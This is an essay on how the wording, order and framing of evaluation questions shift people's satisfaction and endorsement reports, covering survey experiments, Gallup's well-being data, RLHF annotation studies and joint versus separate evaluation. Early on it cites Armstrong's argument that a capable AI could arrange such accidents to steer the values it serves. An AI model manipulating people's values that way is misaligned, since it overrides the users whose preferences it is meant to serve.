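# How the way a question is asked changes reports of satisfaction and endorsement

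## Why people's own verdicts are used to judge help, and what it means for a verdict to depend on the question

A person's verdict on a meal, a policy or a piece of help depends partly on how someone asks for it. Survey researchers have documented this since about 1940, and psychologists and economists have added experiments. Much of the work concerns two kinds of verdict. A *satisfaction report* is a person's stated rating of how good an outcome is or was for them. An *endorsement report* is a person's statement that they approve of an outcome or a choice, or stand by it. Both are answers to an *evaluation question*, a term that covers the wording, the scale, the order of the items, any alternatives shown and the timing.

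In a much-cited American survey from 1950, interviewers asked whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them write home freely about what they saw, and whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. One group heard the question about Communist reporters first, and another heard the one about American reporters first. According to *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014), 36% would admit Communist reporters when that question came first, and 73% when it came second. According to Stuart Armstrong's *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, 90% agreed that American reporters should work freely in the Soviet Union when that question came first, and 66% when it came second.

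The effect has also been found since the Cold War. In 2020 Stark, Silber and colleagues, in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, reported testing for the same kind of effect among 25,640 people in the United States and eleven other countries. They found it wherever the conditions they had specified as necessary were met. But order often makes no difference. *Question order effects* describes a German online experiment on political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, in which swapping the two questions barely changed the answers.

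Armstrong asks what the "true" values were of the people whose answers depended on the order. Some respondents presumably had firm views on press freedom or national security, and no ordering would have moved them. Most, he thinks, held soft versions of both, and the opening question brought one of the two to mind more strongly. He calls such values underdetermined. The person's attitudes do not fix an answer, so it is a mistake to go looking for the real one, much as it would be to ask whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 football World Cup. (A reader replied that Argentina plainly did.)

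Armstrong argues that if accidents such as question order settle what a person values, a capable enough AI can arrange the accidents and so steer the values it was supposed to serve. But if nothing of that kind may settle them, the AI has no values to act on. Somebody has to decide what should settle them, and Armstrong holds that this decision is itself a value judgment. In his example, whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values depends on whether one wants it to, and a sober person will probably decide. One commenter suggested that an AI should leave the incoherence in people's values alone and present the world to them in ways they would approve of. The reply was that choosing how to present the world amounts to choosing among their values.

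### Why a helper asks

A helper who could look up a person's consistent ranking of outcomes would avoid these problems. Economists represent such a ranking with a *utility function*, a rule u that gives each outcome a number so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y, and u(x) = u(y) exactly when they are indifferent. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the person can compare any two outcomes (completeness) and if, whenever they like x at least as much as y and y at least as much as z, they like x at least as much as z (transitivity). The numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, and the person doesn't need to have them in mind.

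A person lacks a utility function when either condition fails. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Vienna and Vienna to Rome would need u(Rome) > u(Paris) > u(Vienna) > u(Rome), which no set of numbers satisfies. Someone else may be unable to compare two careers at all, which is different from finding them equally good. The reporter survey hints at a less obvious failure, in which a person may rank the options consistently under each way of asking, but differently each time. No single utility function then fits the person's answers to every question, even though one fits the answers to each.

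*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) starts from the law on fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who owe loyalty and care to the person they act for. These duties apply when that person cannot specify in advance everything the fiduciary should do. The fiduciary has to fill in the rest by assessing the person's best interests, and the person can review the fiduciary's conduct afterwards. AI assistants are in much the same position. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines them as systems that plan and carry out actions for a user "in line with the user's expectations", and those expectations leave a great deal open.

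Asking whether the user is satisfied, or stands by the result, is easy and needs no theory of what is good for people. It also leaves the judgment with the person who has to live with the outcome. But there is very little to check the answer against. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a question about someone's hourly pay has a true answer that a researcher could, at least in theory, get from another source, while a question about their opinion has no such outside answer.

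Suppose an AI assistant draws up two plans for a trip. Plan A has four sights and no faults, while Plan B has seven sights and one booking error. The traveller has never had to weigh sights against errors, and the assistant has to work out which plan serves them better.

### Noise, shifts and reversals

We write r(x, q) for the report a person gives on outcome x when asked evaluation question q. If the person had a utility function and reported it faithfully on a fixed scale, r would depend only on x.

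Some of the variation in r is harmless. The traveller might give plan A an 8 on Monday and a 7 on Thursday in answer to the same question. Let m(x, q) be the average over many such repetitions. Then r(x, q) = m(x, q) + e, where e is random *noise* that averages to zero, so a researcher can remove it by asking many times and averaging the answers.

A *shift* is a change in the level of reports that comes from the question and persists when the measurement is repeated: m(x, q) differs from m(x, q′) although x is the same. A *reversal* is a change in which of two outcomes comes out as better: m(A, q) > m(B, q) but m(A, q′) < m(B, q′). Every reversal on a common scale involves a shift, because at least one of the ratings must have changed, but many shifts involve no reversal. If friendlier wording adds a point to both plans' ratings, for example, the traveller still rates the same plan higher.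 The order reverses only if the new wording raises the lower plan's rating, relative to the other's, by more than the original gap between them.

In the reporter survey, support for letting in American reporters exceeded support for letting in Communist ones in both question orders, by 30 percentage points in one and 17 in the other. But whether a majority favored letting Communist reporters in depended on the order.

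Standard theories of rational choice rule out such effects with two conditions. *Description invariance* requires the same report when only the description of the outcome changes. A traveller should give plan B the same rating whether it is described as "one booking error" or "every booking correct but one", provided that the two phrases tell the traveller the same thing. *Procedure invariance* requires different methods of eliciting a preference to give the same result. This condition concerns only the order of the options, because a mark out of ten can't be compared numerically with a sum in euros. A traveller who rates B above A should also choose B over A and offer more money for B.

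### Comparing groups and comparing a person with themselves

Most of the evidence comes from *between-subjects* designs, which survey researchers call split-ballot experiments. The researcher divides people into comparable groups, gives each group a different version of the question and compares the answers. Kalton and Schuman acknowledge that this method tests whether answers are consistent across versions but usually cannot show which version is better.

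Each respondent in the reporter survey heard the questions in only one order, so the results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. They support a claim about what people would have said. If the groups were alike, at least 37% of people (73 minus 36) would have refused Communist reporters when that question came first and admitted them when it came second. The share could be as high as 64%, the proportion who refused when the question came first, but the percentages don't show which people these are.

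Even that inference can fail when ratings are averaged. Suppose two travellers prefer plan B and a third prefers plan A, however the question is asked. Under one version of the question, the first two rate B one point above A and the third rates A three points above B, so A's average is a third of a point higher. Under another version, the first two rate B three points above A and the third rates A one point above B, so B's average is five thirds of a point higher. The plan with the higher average has changed, although every traveller still prefers the same plan as before.

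An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. Tom W. Smith's *Conditional Order Effects* (1982) examined surveys that asked about confidence in major companies either before or after six statements of discontent, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer. Hearing the statements first lowered confidence overall. Among people who agreed with three of the six, 10.1% expressed a great deal of confidence when asked after the statements, compared with 33.0% when asked before. Among people who agreed with none, the share was higher after the statements (51.5%) than before (40.0%). The groups were small, with between 40 and 94 people each, but if the pattern is real, question order affected more people's answers than the overall figure suggests.

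A *within-subjects* design asks the same person both versions of a question, so researchers can see whether the answers contradict each other. But the earlier answer can affect the later one, as it evidently did with the reporters, and people who remember what they said may try to stick to it. Smith suggested asking each of two questions twice, in four different sequences. Under certain assumptions, this would isolate the effect of order within a single respondent. He also suggested repeating a question later in the interview, in a different context, and having the interviewer resolve any discrepancy on the spot.

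### Three readings of a question effect

Suppose the traveller sees each plan alone and rates A 9 and B 7, then sees both together and picks B. This has at least three possible interpretations, with quite different consequences for the assistant.

The traveller may have *used the scale differently*. A 9 could mean "excellent for a short, simple trip" and a 7 "a little disappointing for such an ambitious one". In that case the traveller thought B was the better trip all along, and the two numbers were never comparable. Smith notes a similar tendency in surveys. When people rate a series of items on one criterion, an item tends to get either its highest or its lowest average rating when it comes first, perhaps because people have not yet decided what the ends of the scale mean. If this is all that happened, the assistant can recover the ranking by defining what each rating means.

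Or the traveller may have answered a different question each time, judging whether the assistant had done its job properly when shown one plan, and which trip they wanted when shown two. Both answers can be sincere and correct. Smith gives the example of "what kind of car do you own?", which would bring more answers like "a van" or "a convertible" when asked alone, and more model names when asked after questions about brands of washing machine and television. Kalton and Schuman report that 34% of respondents said driving standards in general had fallen when interviewers asked about them first. After a question about young drivers, the figure was 27%, possibly because some people took "general" to mean drivers other than the young ones.

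Smith proposed asking people afterwards which drivers they had had in mind. This check is sensible but may not always work. Kalton and Schuman mention an experiment on abortion in which the order of two questions changed people's answers, but the explanations they gave to open follow-up questions did not differ with the order.

The remaining possibility is that there was no settled verdict to report. Psychologists use the term *constructed preference* for one that a person forms while answering instead of recalling an existing opinion. People can produce opinions on the spot. In experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, 30% of respondents gave a view on proposed laws that few if any of them could have known about, and an explicit "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. In Smith's result on confidence in companies, the largest drop came among people in the middle of the discontent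 scale, and he suspected that many of them may have had no fixed attitude and so were easier to sway. His checks gave this little support, since the middle group was no less educated and no more likely to answer "don't know", and he called the explanation plausible but unproven. A constructed preference can still rest on things the person cares about, but the evaluation question has helped to form it, so the assistant has no earlier verdict to recover.

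Armstrong reads the reporter survey in this last way. Smith's explanation is closer to a change of question. He suggests that hearing about both countries' reporters brings to mind a norm of equal treatment, so people make their second answer consistent with their first. *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* gives figures from a later run of the experiment that fit this explanation fairly well. Nearly everyone who would admit Communist reporters also wanted access for American ones, whatever the order. Among those who would refuse Communist reporters, 21.6% wanted access for American ones when the Communist question came first, compared with 40.0% when the American question came first. This comparison is imperfect because the order also changed how many people refused. Stark and colleagues found that education made no difference to the size of the effects they tested. That is weak evidence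 against Armstrong's idea that people are most changeable on issues they have thought about least, since education is a poor measure of how much someone has thought about any one issue.

The two explanations are compatible. Someone can believe firmly in equal treatment, distrust Communist newspapers just as firmly, and never have decided which matters more when they conflict. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) reports suggestive evidence from another survey. Its method estimates a person's ideal answer to each question separately from the weight they give that question. Putting one question first lowered the stated answer to the other by about half a scale point, though this was only marginally significant. The weight on the first question rose more clearly, by about 0.08 where the two weights sum to one, while the estimated ideal answers moved only weakly. Similarly, the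 traveller could be quite sure that more sights are better and that booking errors are bad, but have no fixed view of how many extra sights would make up for an error.

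## The wording and order of questions

People can rate a trip plan out of ten without ever having decided how many extra sights make up for a booking error. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide answering such a question into four steps. The person works out what the question is about, recalls relevant beliefs and feelings, combines them into a judgment, and fits the judgment to the available answers. On this view, an attitude is a network of beliefs, memories and feelings, and most questions don't correspond to any single item in it. An earlier question or a different wording can affect each step, so answers can vary from week to week even when the network stays the same.

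### From question to answer

The first step, interpreting the question, matters most when the question is obscure. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people whether they favoured the Monetary Control Bill, a measure before Congress that few of them knew anything about. Immediately after a block of questions about inflation, 27.5% were in favour, compared with 12.5% after neutral questions, and slightly fewer people said they didn't know. Scattering the same inflation questions through the questionnaire had no such effect (8.8% were in favour). Respondents apparently took the block as a hint that the bill was meant to fight inflation. In a repeat with another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question made clear what the issue was.

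Sher, McKenzie and colleagues point out that the usual norms of rational choice assume people have the same information however a question is worded, and that this is often false. If an assistant asks a traveller "How serious is the booking error in plan B?", the traveller may reasonably infer that the assistant considers it serious. Some context effects are sensible responses to cues like this. But the answer then partly reflects the assistant's wording, and an assistant that takes it at face value will mistake that influence for the traveller's own opinion.

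Earlier questions also affect what people include in later answers. A traveller who has just rated the hotel may leave it out when asked next about "the trip", because mentioning it again would seem redundant.

The second step is retrieval. People don't recall everything they know about an issue, especially in a survey interview, where time is short and they have little at stake. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare retrieval to drawing a sample in which the most accessible beliefs are overrepresented, and a belief may be accessible only because the previous question touched on it. Wording could also affect retrieval by leading respondents to recall what went well when asked "How satisfied were you?" and what went badly when asked "How dissatisfied were you?", even if both questions offer the same set of answers. Surveys usually ask the first question, which may partly explain why customer satisfaction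 ratings cluster towards the favourable end of the scale.

The person then has to make a judgment out of whatever came to mind. Tourangeau and Rasinski draw here on Norman Anderson's information integration theory, in which people place each belief on a scale, give it a weight and combine the results, for example by averaging:

J = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is how favourable belief i is and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the traveller thinks of plan B's sights (9), its hotel (7) and its booking error (2). With equal weights, the plan gets a 6. If an earlier question about errors doubles the weight on the error, the plan gets (9 + 7 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 5, although the traveller's views of the sights, hotel and error haven't changed.

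An earlier question can also supply a standard of comparison. American surveys have asked whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who doesn't want any more children, and whether it should be legal if there is a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. More people say yes to the second question, and asking it first lowers support on the other, presumably because not wanting another child then looks like a weaker reason. According to the National Academies' *When I'm 64* (2006), the order made a difference of 19.5 percentage points among younger respondents and none among those aged 65 and over. So the order of the questions would affect how far the generations appear to disagree.

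Tourangeau and Rasinski call the effect *carryover* when the later answer becomes more consistent with the earlier material, as with inflation and the bill, and *backfire* when it becomes less consistent, as with abortion.

In the last step, the person picks one of the permitted answers and may adjust it to agree with what they said earlier or to make a better impression. The pressure to treat both countries' reporters alike would affect the answer at this step. The order of the answers can also matter. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from telephone surveys by the polling company Gallup. They found mostly *recency effects*, in which people lean towards the option they heard last, and these were most common when the question or the options were hard to follow. Written rating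 scales seem less vulnerable to order effects. Mackinnon and Wang, in *Response-order effects in questionnaires*, reversed the order of a five-point agreement scale for questions about personality and well-being, and found very small effects among 774 undergraduates.

Several of these processes can operate at once and in opposite directions, so Tourangeau and Rasinski thought that context effects would be hard to predict and sometimes hard to replicate.

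### Political questions and the ladder of life

The clearest evidence on satisfaction reports arose more or less by accident. In January 2008 Gallup began interviewing 1,000 Americans a day about their lives. Interviewers asked them to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Because it was an election year, Gallup put some questions about politics at the start of the interview.

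The economist Angus Deaton wanted to use ladder scores to follow Americans through the financial crisis. *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans* (Deaton 2011) reports that the average score jumped on 6 April 2009 because of a change in the questionnaire, rather than any event that day. It was the largest change in the three years he studied. Going by the usual relation between ladder scores and national income, income per head would have had to more than double to produce it.

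For the three months before the jump, Gallup had asked a random half of its sample the political questions first, while the other half began with the ladder. The half asked about politics first placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. That is about as far as the average had fallen over the whole of 2008, and only a little less than the effect of becoming unemployed on a person's own rating. Most people keep their jobs in any given year, so unemployment lowers the average much less than asking everyone the political questions first would. Deaton estimated that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much. On the day of President Obama's inauguration, neither half was asked any political questions, and the gap between them was only 0.15 of a rung.

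The effect persisted after about sixteen more questions, most of them about health. People who had heard the political questions were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They were also 1.7 points more likely to report stress on the previous day, but no less likely to report happiness, enjoyment or smiling. Earlier questions may influence these reports less because it is easier to remember whether one smiled yesterday than to sum up a life. However, the questions about feelings also came later in the interview, so their distance from the political questions may explain the difference just as well.

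Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered life evaluations only among people who disapproved of that direction. Asking African Americans about Obama's performance raised their life evaluations. The political questions also shifted comparisons between age groups in favour of the elderly and changed the ranking of population groups. The evidence for the result among people who disapproved is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop in life evaluations, because Gallup could not randomly assign people's opinions as it did the questions. But the result fits the account of retrieval quite well, since the question brought the state of the country to mind and its effect on people's answers depended on what they thought of that state.

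These differences make it harder to correct for question order afterwards. If the political questions lowered every answer by 0.6, a researcher could add 0.6 back. But when they lower some groups' answers and raise others', adding the same amount to every answer leaves comparisons between those groups wrong, and correcting each group separately requires knowing in advance which groups respond differently.

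### Trying to remove the effect

On 6 April 2009, Gallup added a question between the political ones and the ladder. This *transition question* asked people to think about their personal life and say whether they were satisfied with it. After it was added, the gap between the two halves of the sample fell from 0.6 of a rung to less than 0.1. The World Happiness Report (2013) gives the reduction as over 80%. In August, Gallup cut the political questions to a single one about Obama, and after that the two averages were indistinguishable.

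The transition question's effect on people's answers is less clear. The World Happiness Report warns that drawing attention to someone's personal life may lead them to think mainly of family and relationships when they evaluate their life overall. The half of the sample that started with the ladder did not get the transition question. The close match between the halves could therefore mean that the question stopped people from thinking about politics, or that it had a favourable influence that offset the political one. The averages would look the same in both cases, but in the second, people's answers would still be affected by what the survey had drawn their attention to.

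Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 4,500 online participants and again found that asking about the political atmosphere affected reports of well-being. They tested three remedies, which used either extra questions or a text to redirect people's attention, and one of them reduced the effect. In a nationally representative sample of 906 people, they found the effect again but did not replicate the remedy's success.

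Everyone in the 2008 data had heard political questions, so Gallup had to estimate what they would otherwise have said. It used their background and their answers about their standard of living, based on how these related to the ladder among people who had not heard political questions in 2009. The correction raised the 2008 average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans whom Gallup classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%, but it did not change estimates of where people expected to stand in future. The 0.3-point rise in the average is only about half the 0.6-point gap in the experiment, so the larger figure should probably not be applied to every year and every political question.

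Even so, the correction changed Deaton's account of the crisis. In the raw data, Americans seemed to have more than recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising, but the corrected data showed them still below their January 2008 level at the end of 2010.

### Asking about the parts before the whole

Politics is at best a small part of most people's lives, so its influence on the ladder seems like contamination. But people arguably ought to have work, health and family in mind when they evaluate their lives as a whole. In *Unpacking the Determinants of Life Satisfaction*, Angelini, Bertoni and Corazzini (2014) asked university students about their overall life satisfaction, in some cases after drawing attention to income, family, job, friends, romantic relationships and health. Only showing students the list made no difference, while asking them to rate their satisfaction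 with each item raised the average rating of life overall.

The published version, *Unpacking the determinants of life satisfaction* (2017), adds that the overall ratings were less spread out and more closely related to the ratings of the parts, and treats this as a gain in reliability and validity. If some students would otherwise have thought only of their exams and others only of a new relationship, having them all consider the same six things should indeed remove some accidental differences. But people who have just given six ratings may also feel that the seventh ought to agree with them, which would strengthen the relation even if the overall rating were no better a measure of anything. The list also omits things, such as faith or politics, that some people might otherwise have considered.

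Like other split-ballot experiments, this comparison can't show which version got closer to the students' real opinion of their lives. Anyone who prefers the ratings given after the list is deciding that a good evaluation takes account of these six things, which may well be sensible.

The order of two questions can change how closely their answers are related. Bet On It's *Grist for Arnold's Mill* quotes Daniel Kahneman and colleagues describing an experiment in which students were asked how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the last month. The correlation between the answers was about zero (−0.012) when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together, so this result doesn't show whether students became happier or unhappier on average. When the dating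 question came first, students with many dates may have rated their lives higher and those with few may have rated them lower, leaving the average about the same.

Such effects also vary between groups. McClendon and O'Brien (1988), in *Question-order effects on the determinants of subjective well-being*, asked a general question about well-being either before or after questions about eight parts of life. They found several order effects among married people and none among the unmarried. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues, in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, found that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the parts of life that were going best, especially when they had rated the parts first. The same change of order can evidently lead people to combine their ratings differently.

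### How much of this survives

Some psychologists drew a much stronger conclusion from results like the dating experiment. They held that people do not know how happy they are in general and build an answer from whatever mood or thought is present. Robinson and Klein (2018), in *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, compare this with two alternatives. People might judge each part of their life against some standard and average the results. Or they might remember a verdict they reached earlier, much as a regular coffee drinker knows they like coffee without deliberating.

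Robinson and Klein conclude that no single model is enough. Satisfaction reports are fairly stable over time, which would be odd if people built them entirely from passing thoughts, and they seem "somewhat resistant to priming", or attempts to influence them by bringing particular ideas to mind. Robinson and Klein think early work on mood and priming overstated how malleable the reports are. The reports also respond to real events, and some changes, such as disability, appear to lower them permanently. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack goes further on his blog, Replication Index, where he calls the evidence for extreme sensitivity to context weak and accuses its proponents of citing studies selectively.

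In many experiments, order had little effect. Besides the unmarried respondents and the reversed rating scales, one example is the German experiment in *Question order effects*, where order affected neither people's answers nor how long they took to answer.

I don't think these results refute the Gallup experiment, because answers can be stable over time even when the order of the questions affects them. If a survey asks the same people the same questions in the same order every year, any order effect recurs every year. People who gave high ratings will still give higher ratings than others, so the correlation between years can be high even if the questionnaire lowers everyone's answers.

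Whether an effect counts as small depends on what the researcher wants to detect. A difference of 0.6 of a rung would not make someone who places their life at 3 look like someone who places it at 8, but national averages normally move so slowly that it was enough to hide the course of a financial crisis. An assistant checking whether a traveller liked or hated a trip can probably ignore question order. If it is comparing two good plans whose ratings differ by half a point, the order may determine which one is rated higher.

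Some questions, notably those that stir up feelings or bring up one part of life, can shift reports of life as a whole enough to matter, and they affect different people differently. The stronger claim, that satisfaction reports contain little besides the present context, does not hold up. The World Happiness Report attributes order effects mainly to the questions immediately before, rather than to a question's position in the survey, so it recommends putting questions about well-being near the start or after neutral questions about the household. That seems like good advice, although Gallup's political questions still had an effect sixteen questions later.

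### Choosing between paths in a game

Developers also rely on evaluation questions when they train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people, many of them paid *annotators*, compare pairs of outputs. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which scores further outputs in place of people. They then train the system to produce outputs that score highly. For the scores to be useful, the reward model has to rest on some assumption about what people are comparing when they say they prefer one output to another.

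*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied whether asking a different question would bring people's choices closer to what a preference model assumes. Participants learned a game of steering a vehicle across a grid, then chose between pairs of short paths that started from the same square. In a simplified version of the game, each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50.

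Suppose the goal is four moves away. On the coin path, the vehicle makes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin on each. On the direct path, it makes two moves towards the goal and finds no coins. The *partial return* of a path is the sum of the points earned along it. Each move loses one point and each coin earns one, so the coin path has a partial return of 0 and the direct path has a partial return of −2, which makes the coin path better on this measure.

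*Regret* measures how far a path falls short of the best possible play. It is the sum, over all the moves, of the difference between the best score available before the move and the best score still available once the vehicle has made it, counting the points for the move itself. If chance plays no part, this simplifies to

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

where V is the best score obtainable from a given square. At the start, V is 50 − 4 = 46. The coin path leaves the vehicle six moves from the goal, where V is 44, so its regret is 46 − (0 + 44) = 2. The direct path leaves it two moves from the goal, where V is 48, so its regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. On this measure the direct path is better.

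Reward models commonly convert such differences into probabilities with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the advantage of one path over the other. Here d is 2 on both measures. A model based on partial return therefore predicts that people will choose the coin path 88% of the time, while a model based on regret predicts the same for the direct path. If people choose the direct path because it is the sensible way to the goal, but the model treats them as adding up points, it will underestimate the value of coins.

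The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would direct attention to partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they hoped would direct it to regret. Each group had 9 people. The question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards the partial return model by a small but statistically significant amount (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making moved them slightly towards the regret model, but the shift was not statistically significant, possibly because participants already tended to follow that model and had less room to move.

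This evidence is weak. With 9 people per group, one or two unusual participants could affect the result. The p-value may also be too low, because the significance test compared individual choices, and many choices by one person carry less information than the same number by different people.

A follow-up with 10 people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Regret ignores bad luck, whereas another measure, the *change in expected return*, includes it by counting the points earned and how much better or worse the vehicle's prospects have become. The researchers wrote a question to encourage this second measure: "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It brought choices significantly closer to the regret model, but not to the intended one. The question about decision-making, which was meant to bring choices closer to the regret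 model, had no significant effect. It seems that changing the wording can affect choices in ways the researcher cannot predict.

The wording also affected what the reward models learned. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained models on each group's choices and checked how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal play, defined as getting more than 90% of the way from random play to the best possible. In the game without chance, both altered questions led to near-optimal play more often than the neutral one if the reward model made the matching assumption. In the game with tunnels, this held for "prefer to start with", but the results for "better decision-making" were mixed. These judgments come from comparing curves, not from a statistical test. Stronger interventions changed choices more reliably. When participants could see each path's partial return or regret on the screen, or had practised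 calculating it for the same game, their choices moved significantly towards the intended model in every case.

In the experiment, unlike in the Gallup survey, the researchers had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth, so participants did not have to work out how much they cared about coins. The shift therefore seems to reflect a change in which question they were answering, not a change in their values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the measures mostly disappears when annotators compare single replies from a chatbot, but it could matter for long tasks. If an assistant books a sensible flight and a storm cancels it, a traveller can say without contradiction that the decision was good and the outcome bad.

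### General priorities and ratings of particular answers

Developers can also ask people what they want from an AI in general, and many products have a settings page for this. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared such statements with ratings of actual answers. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people in 35 countries first rated how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on. The participants then held conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participants scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

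Length was the feature most strongly related to the scores, though it was not listed in the survey of priorities. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points. Answers containing refusals or disclaimers scored lower, and those with lists and headings scored somewhat higher. The researchers did not vary length experimentally, so longer answers may have been better in ways they did not measure. But participants also tended to perceive longer answers as more factual and informative, so those who said facts mattered most and then gave longer answers higher scores may have been treating length as a sign of information rather than contradicting themselves.

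Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also gave higher ratings for it. They first measured each attribute with a feature of the text, such as the number of figures and names per hundred words for factuality. Averaged over seven attributes, the relation was close to zero, but most of these features were poor measures of what participants perceived. When the researchers used other participants' opinions of each model instead, people who cared more about an attribute did give relatively higher scores to models that others saw as strong on it. This relation vanished when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes. The general priorities were therefore informative about the qualities people perceived, but not about the concrete features that went with high ratings.

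People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their relative priorities among the general attributes added no detectable information about the weight they gave to length. The method for finding requests in written comments missed most of the indirect ones, so the true relation between requests and ratings could be stronger or weaker than the estimate.

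The order of the items in PRISM's priorities survey made little difference. PRISM randomised the order for each person, and an item's position shifted its importance rating by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no significant effect overall. Ratings here depended far more on whether people were asked about an abstract quality or a particular answer.

It is not yet clear how much an assistant could gain by asking more specific questions. Chen and colleagues built a model that predicted which of two answers a person would score higher, and it was right 65.8% of the time without any information about that person. Adding people's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. Adding their specific comments from other conversations raised it by 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model, still with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Participants had a median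 of only six conversations each, which is little data for learning preferences such as answer length.

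## Judging an outcome alone or beside an alternative

The people who scored AI answers for PRISM could compare up to four replies to the same prompt, but someone who asks an assistant a question usually gets only one. Psychologists call judging two or more outcomes side by side *joint evaluation*, and judging one outcome alone *separate evaluation*. Switching between them can reverse the ranking of two outcomes, even if the question and the scale stay the same.

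The standard example is a pair of second-hand music dictionaries. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and had between $10 and $50 to spend on a dictionary. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Students who saw both offered considerably more for the torn one (p < 0.001). Students who saw only the intact dictionary offered more on average than students who saw only the torn one. That gap alone could be chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two ways of asking almost certainly isn't (p < 0.001).

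### Why some attributes are hard to judge alone

According to Hsee, most students know a torn cover is bad but don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. If they see only one dictionary, 10,000 entries and 20,000 entries make much the same impression, so the price they give depends on the cover. If they see both, they can tell that one has twice as many entries, and this starts to affect the price. Seeing both changes their judgment of the cover less, because its condition was already clear. A student who cares enough about the number of entries will then value the torn dictionary more.

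*Evaluability* is how easily a person can tell whether a given value of an attribute is good or bad. Someone can understand a value without being able to judge it. A traveller, for example, knows what $50 is but may not know whether $50 a night is a good price for a hotel in an unfamiliar country. Evaluability also varies between people. A music librarian could presumably judge the first dictionary without seeing the second.

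In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how knowing about other scores changes ratings of a single score. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Some knew only that higher was better, some knew the average score (1,250), and some knew the worst and best scores (1,100 and 1,400).

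| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst and best scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no further information rated the highest score only 0.7 points above the lowest on average, although the two scores were 300 points apart. This difference in ratings was not statistically significant. Students who knew the average score mainly distinguished scores below it from scores above it. Students who knew the range rated the highest score more than five points above the lowest.

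If evaluability causes the reversals, changing what people know should make a reversal appear or disappear. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion figure of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a figure of 0.01%. All 202 students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Among those told nothing more, students who saw one player offered an average of $212 for the better-sounding one and $256 for the larger one, while students who saw both offered $228 and $204. Other students also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player ($222 against $177) or both ($222 against $186). Most of the change came from students who saw only the larger player, who offered $79 less for it once they knew that its sound was among the worst on the market.

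In another of Hsee's experiments, extra information produced a reversal. One television was rated 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and another was rated 40 and 18. The 98 students saw either one set or both, and at first knew only that higher numbers were better. The clearer television attracted higher offers in both conditions, although the difference was not significant when students saw one set. Hsee then told them that the warranty rating was its length in months. Students who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one now tended to offer more for the set with the longer warranty. That tendency was not significant by itself (p = 0.12), though the reversal was. A helper who explains only one attribute of an outcome may therefore increase the difference between how people judge it alone and how they judge it beside an alternative.

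Poor evaluability may also explain why people sometimes ignore quantities that they would surely say matter. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey in which different groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Few people know how many bird deaths is a lot. In a different study, people who each valued several goods of different sizes were much more sensitive to size.

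### The two trips in numbers

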